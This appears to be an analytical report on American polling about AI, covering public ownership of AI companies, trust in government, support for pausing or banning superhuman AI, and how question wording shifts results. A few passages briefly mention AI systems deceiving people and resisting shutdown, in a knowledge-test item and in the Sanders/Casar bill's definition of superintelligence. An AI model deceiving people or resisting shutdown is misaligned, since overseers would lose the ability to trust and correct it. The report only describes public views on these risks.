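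Even after reading the objections, more people supported than opposed 61 of the 79 policies. The 12 most popular led by at least 40 points, which means at least 70% support. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on ownership, taxation or income support. CSAIP notes that ownership and tax policies rely on the least familiar mechanisms, so support for them might grow as people learn how they work. It might also shrink, especially if voters see opponents' advertisements before they see an explanation. These comparisons between categories don't show how much support a particular fund would get.

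All these polls surveyed Americans, who would receive the money. People elsewhere might answer differently, particularly those who would lose half their shares in the companies.

### Trust in government and in AI companies

If the public owned AI companies, some public body would have to manage the shares, so it matters whether people trust the government more than the companies. Verasight ran its June survey during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, and asked respondents whom they trusted more to determine whether it was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%.

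More people had a view on who should decide such disputes in general. About half (49%) thought the government should have the final say, 15% thought AI companies should, and 35% were unsure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) backed the government almost equally. Only 9% of respondents thought the companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

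People can prefer the government to a company without having confidence in the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports on a survey from February 17 to 23, 2026, which asked about the government and companies separately. The table gives the share of US adults with little or no confidence in each, grouping people who lean towards a party with its supporters.

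| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, and distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. People seem to have been judging the administration in office at the time as well as the government's ability to regulate AI.

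CBS News (2026) found similar doubts in a survey of 2,064 adults conducted May 13 to 15. Two-thirds thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Republicans were divided, while most Democrats and independents were doubtful. Large majorities also thought AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers.

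In June 2026, 52% of voters chose big tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 35% chose tech companies and 58% chose the government. Fox interviewed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Big tech's 5-point lead could be due to chance, but the change since 2019 is much too large for that.

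In May 2026, 54% of voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% thought the federal government should, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Voters who want the industry to take responsibility don't necessarily trust it. They may simply think that companies should fix the problems they cause.

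### Distrusting both and still wanting a stake

At least 26% of the people Pew surveyed had little or no confidence in either the government or the companies (67 + 59 − 100). If 69% of Verasight's respondents supported the fund and 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic, at least 39% supported the fund without saying they trusted the government more. Many of them probably had no opinion on the dispute.

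These views can go together partly because taking a share of the profits requires much less trust than handing over control. Someone may think federal officials could never judge whether a model is safe, and not trust AI companies to do it either, but still want part of the profits. Similarly, an Alaskan can distrust both the oil companies and the state and still be glad of the yearly dividend. Most Americans don't seem to object to private business as such. In CBS's August poll, two-thirds called the free market good for the economy, while half wanted the government to do "a lot" to make the system fair, according to WKMG ClickOrlando (2026), a Florida television station's website.

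But the government would still handle the money. UMass Amherst's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,000 people from August 21 to 26, 97% thought there was at least some corruption in the federal government, and about three-quarters thought there was a great deal. People with that view might support a fund that had to pay every citizen directly but have doubts about Sanders's, because Congress would decide how to spend its income.

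Distrust can also be a reason to divide control. A person who fears both big tech and big government may not want either to be fully in charge of AI. Sanders's plan, which splits the votes equally between the fund and private shareholders, might suit that person much better than full nationalisation.

Other people may distrust the politicians now in office but not public bodies in general. Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) found that 74% of voters favoured a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, but only 37% approved of how Trump was managing AI. At least 37% of voters therefore wanted the agency without approving of the president's record on AI. Their support for public ownership may depend largely on how independent the owner was of the president.

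## What does the public say about slowing or halting AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but fewer want to stop its development, even for a while. In September 2026, 64% told one pollster that the pace was too fast and 48% told another that they favoured a pause. Support for a permanent ban on superhuman AI has ranged from 30% to 68%, mostly because pollsters offered people different choices.

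### The pace of AI

The best recent evidence on public views of the pace of AI is a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation that recruits its panel at random. They surveyed 2,140 US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

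Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. In Pew Research Center's February survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about right" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% weren't sure. Blue Rose Research got 57% for "too fast" in March, and YouGov got 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown shortly before the AP-NORC poll, but their warnings don't seem to have changed many minds about the pace, since that poll's 64% is almost the same as Pew's figure from seven months earlier.

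It is less clear which age groups are most concerned. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported the opposite, with voters aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say "too quickly". However, Fox asked about the *use* of AI, while AP-NORC asked about its development. Young people use AI more, so they may be comfortable with current tools but worried about future ones.

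Someone can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular policy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to AI. A limit on driverless trucks might satisfy him without slowing AI research.

### Slowing down

In March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to an Ipsos poll cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In the same poll, 76% felt that people need to keep up with AI's advancement. At least 42% therefore agreed with both statements (66 + 76 − 100), perhaps because they would like a slower pace but don't expect one.

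Support for going slowly is higher when a question presents the alternative as risky. Fox surveyed 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025. About 80% favoured a careful approach that manages the risks, and about 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% wanted speed even if it meant mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Both questions make the slower option sound sensible, because few people would say they favour mistakes. The results probably overstate how many people would accept a real drawback, such as waiting longer for a new medicine.

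Competition with China is one reason many people want development to continue. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS from September 16 to 18, 2026, most thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and respondents preferred to slow it down. A country can slow down and stay ahead only if it has a comfortable lead or its rivals slow down too, which would probably take an international agreement. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), likely voters read arguments for and against working with other countries on shared safety standards, and then 55% supported it and 26% opposed it.

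Many Americans also oppose the new data centres that AI companies need to grow. In October 2026, 66% opposed building more in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Blocking data centres would slow AI down, but people can oppose them because of noise, water use or electricity bills without objecting to better models.

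### A temporary pause

In an online poll for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, the London polling firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults about pausing AI development. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results by how respondents voted in 2024.

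| Answer | All | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know | 22% | 16% | 13% |

Excluding those who didn't know, 61% favoured the pause. The published choice didn't specify how long the pause would last, who would enforce it, or whether China would pause too. Some supporters might change their minds if told that only American companies would stop.

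Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Across the six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The other four countries were the United States, Canada, France and Spain. A pause was more popular than continuing in every country, but only Britain passed 50%, by less than the margin of error of 2.2 points. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, nevertheless describes the result as a majority for a pause.

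In both Britain and Canada, 53% would also accept falling behind other countries in AI if that made its development safer. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that opposes heavy regulation of new technology, told Politico that the poll fits the usual pattern of panic about technology. He argued that most people have not felt AI's benefits but have heard frightening stories about its future. In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. If he is right, support for a pause should shrink as more people use AI.

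The American evidence for this is mixed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it in August 2026, compared with half of all Americans. But a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute found that frequent users were more open than other people to developing AI without restrictions.

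### A ban until AI is safe

A large majority of likely voters think AI companies should hold off building systems that are smarter than people until they have shown that they can keep them under control. In an AI Policy Institute online poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, 82% agreed with this, 8% disagreed and 10% weren't sure. Republicans (83%) and Democrats (84%) agreed at about the same rate. The poll's margin of error was 4.2 points.

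Taken literally, this is a stronger demand than Politico's pause, because it might never end. But the statement mentions no drawbacks, and agreeing with it feels like endorsing basic safety. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, only 21% of the same voters chose a ban until safety was proved.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, commissioned a more detailed survey. FLI is not neutral, and its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) accuses many leading AI companies of hampering efforts to create meaningful safeguards. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through online panels from September 29 to October 5, 2025, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points.

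Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" works independently and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing illness or running a company's strategy. This is close to what most people mean by AGI. "Superhuman AI" far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks and can design better AI systems. After rating the possible benefits and risks of each kind, respondents chose how developers should proceed.

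| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Views the pollster classed as "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

About 4% of respondents fit none of these groups. FLI's headline figure of 64% on superhuman AI combines the first two rows. Slightly more of that 64% would accept superhuman AI if it were safe than would never accept it.

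FLI also reports that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". Those 5% wanted AI developed "as quickly as possible". Another 11% or 12%, depending on the kind of AI, wanted it developed through normal business processes, which arguably better describes how companies worked in 2025. Counting both groups, support for the status quo may be 16% or 17%, about three times FLI's figure but still low.

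The descriptions respondents read could have influenced their answers. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that many AI researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI rapidly, perhaps within weeks, but few believed it. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. The survey covered benefits as well as dangers, but it made people think about extinction and loss of control just before they chose.

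Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI by asking which of 16 things it could already do. Among those with high scores, 79% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. FLI takes this to mean that better-informed people want tighter safeguards. But the test included whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who had read a lot about AI's dangers would do well on those questions, so the choice of questions explains part of the link between knowledge and fear.

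### A permanent ban

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

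The 68% who supported the bill are more than twice the 30% who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The different answer options explain the gap better than a change in public opinion, though opinion may also have shifted in the year between the two polls. Data for Progress asked about the pause and the ban as one proposal, so people who liked only the pause had to accept or reject both. Bryson Gillette let respondents choose to wait until superhuman AI was safe, and 34% did. Adding them to the 30% gives 64%, close to the bill's 68% support.

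A ban on AI as a whole is much less popular than a ban on superintelligence. In Verasight's survey in early June 2026, 17.7% of adults selected a ban on using AI. Presumably, many people who would outlaw superintelligence still want to use existing chatbots.

### How support changes with the demand

Across different pollsters, support does not fall steadily as the proposed measures get stricter. More people supported the AI Policy Institute's open-ended ban (82%) than Politico's pause (48%), most likely because of the wording. Comparing answers from the same respondents is more useful. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other minds, asked Americans about several measures in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

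| Demand | AIMS, 2023 | FLI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation that slows AI, or slow and heavily regulated development | 71% | 73% |
| A pause | 69% (for six months) | 64% (until AI is proved safe) |
| A ban on AI smarter than people | 63% | 30% (never develop it) |

Support falls a little in the AIMS survey and much more in FLI's. AIMS respondents judged each measure separately and could support all of them. FLI's respondents did the same for the first two measures, but for the last they had to choose one position from several. This suggests that many people will accept a ban when asked only about a ban, but prefer a milder option when offered one.

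Some people also agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI when asked if they supported it, but 37% opposed it when asked if they opposed it. The two shares total 108%, so at least 8 points must come from the wording. Similarly, in FLI's survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, although heavily regulated development was the approach they supported most.

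### Fear of extinction

Extinction is the most serious reason given for halting AI, and the share of people who fear it depends on the level of risk used as the cutoff. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in autumn 2026, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future. In Politico's US poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%.

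Two polls suggest that most Americans think AI could end humanity, but only about one in three thinks this is a large risk. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel between October 9 and 13, 2026, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. In Politico's poll, 37% called the danger significant or almost certain.

More people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of other harms than of extinction: 73% for AI hacking secure computers, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for rising inequality. Democrats (40%) were more likely than Republicans (24%) to see a high risk of extinction.

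A halt would reduce all of these risks, at least for a time, but some have milder remedies. A jobs programme or a share of AI's profits might satisfy someone who mainly fears unemployment, but would do little to reassure someone who expects extinction.

### Why AI ranks low as an issue

Voters can worry about AI without making it a priority. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, about half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about, according to Gold's Semafor article *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). A new organisation launched by Alex Bores sponsored the poll. It had no reason to make AI look unimportant, since the AI industry had made Bores a top target when he ran for Congress in New York.

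Voters can want AI to slow down and still choose a candidate because of rents, hospital bills or immigration, so politicians who ignore the 64% who think AI is moving too fast may lose few votes. Surveys that ask people to rank issues can also understate concern about AI, since a driver who fears losing work to self-driving trucks might put "jobs" first and AI last.

### The trend since 2023

The share of people who think AI is developing too fast has probably grown since 2023. In that year's AIMS survey, 49% said the pace was too fast, 30% were content with it, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. In early 2026, 63% said "too fast" in a Pew survey and 57% in a Blue Rose Research survey. Both surveys also let people say they weren't sure. The questions differed, so the rise of 8 to 14 points is approximate.

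Questions that a pollster repeats in the same words give better evidence, and most of them show growing concern about AI. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same period, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. In Fox's polls, the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years, to 63% in December 2025. In Rutgers University's surveys, the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

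Trust in business has changed less. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to Gallup (2026).

There is no comparable sign that more people want a halt. The AIMS survey found 69% in favour of a six-month pause in 2023, and Politico found 48% in favour of a pause in 2026, but this doesn't show a fall either, because Politico's question offered continued development as the alternative and gave its benefits as a reason to continue. Support for a slowdown was already high in 2023, when an AI Policy Institute poll found that 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. People have become more worried since then, but many of them may have already wanted a slower pace.

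### Reader polls

News websites, including the science site Live Science, have also invited their readers to vote on such questions. The results show only the views of readers who chose to vote, which can be very different from those of the public or even the site's other readers.

Suppose a site has 100,000 readers, and 20% of them want to stop AI. These readers feel strongly, so 4% of them vote, compared with 1% of the rest. That gives 800 votes for stopping and 800 against, and the site reports that half its readers want to stop AI. A million readers would cast ten times as many votes, but the result would be just as wrong. Weighting the votes by age or education would not help much.

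Opt-in panels have a milder version of this problem. People usually join them to take surveys in general, so their views on AI have less influence on who answers.

### Halting AI and owning it

None of these polls reports public opinion on both halting AI and owning the companies that build it. In the AAAI survey, researchers answered questions about both, and most supported public ownership and opposed a halt. The public may combine the two views differently, since 69% supported Sanders's fund when Verasight left out his name and 48% supported a pause in Politico's poll. If both figures hold for all adults, between 17% (69 + 48 − 100) and 48% would support both the fund and a pause.

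Pollsters have come closer to the question of public ownership by asking who should make decisions about AI. FLI's respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide whether and how developers build advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth. According to Gold, voters in both parties thought the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. These answers favour public control, but a regulator could provide that without owning shares in AI companies.

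FLI's survey also suggests that ownership could affect how people feel about a halt. In it, 65% of respondents thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. Some of them might accept superhuman AI if the public owned it, while others might be even more afraid of a government having it. A pollster could test this with a split-ballot experiment, asking half the respondents about halting privately owned AI and the other half about halting publicly owned AI.

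Sanders supports both policies, although a long pause would probably shrink his fund and its payments. Voters who support the fund for the money might be less keen on a pause once they owned half the companies.

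## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

When researchers have asked two versions of a question about AI, the answers have usually differed by less than 10 percentage points. Polls by different companies have differed by up to 50 points on what sounds like the same question, but wording is only part of the reason. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview of such surveys, warns that results also depend heavily on whom pollsters ask and when.

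### Naming Senator Sanders

In a June 2026 experiment, Verasight changed only the name attached to a plan to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. Support was 69% when the question credited the plan to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders.

To tell whether chance could explain the gap, we need the margin of error for a difference between two groups, which is larger than the margin for the whole sample. A simple random sample of 1,690 people has a margin of 2.4 points. Verasight gives its margin as 2.8 points, because weighting the answers adds noise. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives the "design effect", (2.8 ÷ 2.4)² ≈ 1.4. Verasight's 1,690 answers are therefore about as informative as 1,200 from a simple random sample. With 849 people in one half and 841 in the other, the 95% margin on the gap is:

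1.96 × √(1.4 × (0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 849 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 841)) ≈ 5.3 points

The 5-point gap is just inside that margin. If Sanders's name made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 6% of such experiments. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points. The name may have had no effect on support for the plan, or may have lowered it by 10 points.

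Sanders's name had a clearer effect on how strongly people felt, apparently making some mild views firmer. The share who "somewhat" supported the plan was 48% when it came from an anonymous senator and 40% when it came from Sanders, a bigger drop than chance would usually produce. Strong support and strong opposition were each 3 points higher with his name.

Among Republicans, support fell by 11 points, from 59% to 48%. That drop is too large to be chance if each half of the sample included at least 220 Republicans, which is likely in a sample of this size. Support also fell by 12 points among people under 30 but did not change among those aged 30 to 49. These age results are harder to interpret. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, so each half probably had around 170 of them, and the margin of error on the 12-point drop is about 11 points. Checking enough subgroups will also eventually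 turn up a large gap by chance. Republicans were the obvious group to check in advance, so their result deserves more trust.

An earlier poll fits the idea that people judge a plan partly by who is behind it. In August 2025, as President Trump was taking a stake in the chipmaker Intel, Plymouth Union Public (PUP) Research asked 600 people about government stakes in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer money. According to The Washington Times (2025), 83% of Republicans were in favour and 51% of Democrats were against. Ten months later, 82% of Democrats supported the unnamed senator's plan for AI companies, and fewer than half of Republicans supported it under Sanders's name. This comparison is only suggestive because the two plans are very different.

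### Two questions from 2023

The AI Policy Institute asked a shorter and a more detailed version of a question about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Sentience Institute reports that 72% preferred to slow down in both versions, while 8% preferred to speed up in the shorter version and 15% in the more detailed one.

The extra support for speeding up matches a fall in the share who chose neither, from 20% to 13%. The detail seems to have helped some undecided people choose without changing the minds of those who wanted a slowdown. That group was 72% in both versions, so a headline with only that figure would not show that the ratio between the two sides fell from nine to one to about five to one.

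In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause on some kinds of AI research. YouGov asked about such a pause in three versions of a question, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worried that such a number would push people towards agreeing. When it reworded the question, it wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly added the view of others who disagreed.

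| Version | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, across three versions | 58–61% | 19–23% | About 20% |
| YouGov, the version that mentioned opposition | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| Rethink Priorities | 51% | 25% | 24% |

Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. But YouGov's version with a statement of opposition got 60%, about the same as its other versions, so hearing that some people disagree can't have made much difference by itself. The neutral option that Rethink Priorities offered doesn't fully explain the lower support either, because among people who took a side, support was 74% in YouGov's version and 67% in Rethink Priorities'.

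The rest of the gap may come from the sample. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and statistically adjusted their answers to represent the country. Support can differ by 15 points between two pollsters even when the wording is almost the same. Monmouth University and Rethink Priorities both asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against in January 2023, while Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% against three months later.

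### Descriptions that contain an assumption

The way a question describes AI can affect people's answers. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities found 48% and suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people picture a hostile or frightening machine.

The answer options also differed. In Monmouth's poll, 46% chose equal amounts of good and harm, while only 19% of Rethink Priorities' respondents were neutral. But the gap remains among people who took a side, of whom 18% in Monmouth's poll and 61% in Rethink Priorities' expected more good. Monmouth's respondents were also less supportive of regulating AI, so they were not simply more worried about AI in general. The description probably affected the answers, but measuring how much would take an experiment.

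The way a question describes a company can have a similar effect. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service published a poll in which RMG Research introduced Intel as a "financially troubled maker of computer chips" before asking about the government's stake. Some people may be more willing to let the government buy into a company in trouble. That description would not fit OpenAI, which has a trillion-dollar valuation.

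### Benefits without costs

Support for public ownership tends to look high when the question includes a reason for it and none against. *Young adults are losing faith in America, free markets* (American Thinker, September 2025) reported a Heartland Institute and Rasmussen Reports poll of likely voters aged 18 to 39, in which 76% agreed that major industries such as health care, energy and big tech should be nationalised "to give more control and equity to the people".

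Respondents could disagree only by turning down both control and equity for the people. The question left out taxes, compensation for shareholders and the risk of poor management. It also combined three industries, so someone who wanted public health care but private software companies had no good answer. In the same poll, 53% wanted a democratic socialist to win the next presidential election. At least 23% of respondents therefore agreed with nationalising major industries without wanting the kind of president most likely to do it.

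Heartland's writers were alarmed by the result, which they described as support for "radical socialist policies". A sponsor's politics are a poor guide to which answer its question encourages, because a policy's opponents sometimes have as much reason as its supporters to show that it is popular.

Mentioning a cost can produce the opposite result. In a TIPP poll of 1,473 Americans taken from June 29 to July 2, 2026, people opposed paying more taxes for social programmes by nearly two to one, according to Issues & Insights (2026), the opinion website that commissioned it. Even Democrats were opposed, by 44% to 42%. The website called government ownership "surprisingly popular" in the same poll. Ownership is cheap for taxpayers only if the government takes the shares without paying for them, as Sanders proposes.

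Pollsters can avoid this problem by first giving people arguments on both sides. The University of Maryland did this in a survey about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. One argument against a ban was that enemies who used such weapons could gain an advantage. After reading both sides, 74% of Americans favoured a treaty. This result is much stronger evidence of support than agreement with a one-sided statement, because people had read a serious objection before answering.

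### Agreeing with either side

Some people agree with whatever statement they read, especially if they haven't thought about the subject. This matters for surveys on AI policy because many of the proposals are new to the public. Rethink Priorities warns that surveys on such topics may collect "pseudo-opinions", which people form only because someone has asked.

This is probably why the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey found 71% support for regulation that slows AI, but 37% opposition when the question was reversed. If everyone would say yes to at least one version, 8% would say yes to both, leaving 63% who consistently supported the regulation and 29% who consistently opposed it. A majority probably does favour the regulation, but a single question made that majority look somewhat larger than it is.

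Asking people to choose between two positions avoids the problem, provided both sound reasonable. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% chose careful development over rapid advancement. Fox News headlined the result as "go slow", but some of those people may have wanted better safety tests without slower development.

### Leaving out "not sure"

People with no opinion must guess or skip the question when a pollster doesn't offer "not sure". Verasight's question about Sanders's fund had four answers, all for or against. Three other questions in the same survey let people say they were unsure or didn't know enough, and between 33% and 56% did so.

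If a third of respondents had answered "not sure" about the fund, and they had come from supporters and opponents in proportion to each group's size, support would have been 46% and opposition 21%. If they had all come from supporters, support would have been 36%. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents in both cases, but they would no longer have been a majority.

Some majorities would remain even under the harsher assumption. Verasight found 89% support for making AI companies publish the results of safety tests, again without a "not sure" option. If a third of all respondents moved from support to "not sure", support would still be 56%.

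Leaving out an "unsure" option can also be mistaken for a different wording effect. In Verasight's survey, 81% supported letting the government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk", on a question that didn't offer "unsure" as an answer. Only 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagreed with an AI company about safety, but that question did offer "unsure", and 35% chose it. Among those who took a side, 77% chose the government, which is close to 81%. The drop from 81% to 49% is therefore weak evidence that people become less supportive when they hear that a company disputes the danger.

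The same thing may have happened with two polls about pausing AI. In September 2026, Bolt reported that 63% of voters in a Wall Street Journal poll favoured a pause. In Politico's poll that month, 48% favoured one, but 22% said they didn't know. Among the rest, support was just over 60%.

### Why CNBC found 19% and Verasight found 69%

The undecided option explains only part of the gap between the CNBC poll that Wilkins reported and Verasight's poll on Sanders's fund. In the CNBC poll, 19% of voters favoured government ownership of US companies and 32% were undecided. Counting all the undecided voters as in favour would raise support to 51%, still 18 points below Verasight's 69%. Excluding them would raise it to 28%, 41 points below.

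| | Verasight, June 2026 | CNBC, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | AI companies | US-based companies |
| Owner | A fund owned by the American public | The federal government |
| Size of the stake | 50% | A portion |
| What people judged | Whether they supported a proposal | Whether ownership was appropriate |
| Option to be undecided | No | Yes |
| Respondents | 1,690 adults | 1,000 registered voters |

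The owner named in the question is probably one of the most important differences in wording. "The American public" includes the person answering, whereas "the federal government" in July 2026 meant the Trump administration. Many Democrats who would like a public fund would not want Trump to run it.

A respondent could also answer the two questions differently without contradiction, because "appropriate" makes people think about the proper role of government, while "support" makes them think about whether they would like the result. Someone could consider public shareholdings generally improper and still want the public to own half of the AI companies as compensation for lost jobs.

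Verasight's respondents had also spent longer thinking about AI's dangers before they reached the question about the fund. They had already answered questions about biological weapons, cyberattacks, job losses, AI systems that people can no longer shut down, and whether AI companies propose regulations mainly for their own benefit. These questions could have made them more willing to take power or money from the companies.

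Support for federal stakes in companies may not be specific to AI. A Wall Street Journal poll that asked about private companies in general found 62% support, almost as much as a question about AI companies attracted. Goddard quotes the Journal's view that a coalition crossing the usual party lines supports a range of such policies.

A pollster could separate the two most important differences with an experiment. It would randomly give 2,000 people one of four questions:

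- The federal government should own half of AI companies.
- A fund owned by the American public should own half of AI companies.
- The federal government should own half of large US companies.
- A fund owned by the American public should own half of large US companies.

Everyone would choose from "support", "oppose" and "not sure". Comparing the 1,000 people asked about the government with the 1,000 asked about the fund would measure the effect of changing the owner, with a margin of error of about 5 points after weighting. Comparing people whose question mentioned AI with people whose question didn't would measure the effect of mentioning AI. If the two effects together came to only 15 points, most of the gap between Verasight and CNBC would have to have another cause.

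### The Intel stake in August 2025

People often react differently to a general principle than to a particular case. In RMG Research's poll, 43% of voters favoured the Intel deal, but only 23% accepted significant government stakes in principle.

About a fifth were unsure on each question, so that option can't explain the difference. Among those with an opinion, 53% favoured the Intel deal and 29% accepted the principle. The deal probably drew more support because the question mentioned that the government would receive the stock in exchange for about $9 billion in grants, which makes the stake sound like payment for public help. The general question gave no reason for the government to own anything.

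PUP Research's poll, taken a few days earlier, suggests that the reason given in the question matters more than whether the question names a company. PUP asked about a broad group of companies but specified that they were part of national security and received taxpayer support, and 62% were in favour. That is far more than RMG found for the principle when it gave no reason, and more than it found for the Intel deal. The samples may explain part of the difference between the two polls, since PUP surveyed 600 people online and weighted them to resemble midterm voters.

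People can favour a deal without wanting the government to use the control that comes with it. When RMG asked what the government should do with its Intel shares, 43% wanted it to sell them as quickly as possible, and 32% wanted it to keep them so that it could influence the company. This suggests that, when a survey asks whether the government should receive shares in AI companies, some of the people who say yes may not want the government to vote those shares.

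A specific proposal can be more or less popular than the general idea behind it. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*, an article on the Verasight result, argues that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in its specifics. The Intel polls show the opposite for government ownership, which was more popular in the specific case. Both patterns are possible because general questions bring different things to mind. "Sharing the wealth from AI" sounds fair, but less so when someone asks who would pay. "Government ownership of companies" sounds alarming, and explaining what the government would get for its money makes it more acceptable.

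### Questions put to AI researchers

In the AAAI survey, 82% supported a statement on public ownership that assumes private entities develop AGI. A researcher might prefer that an international laboratory build it, or that nobody does, and could still agree with the statement as the next best option. If the question had offered all these options, the share choosing public ownership of privately developed AGI would probably have been lower than 82%.

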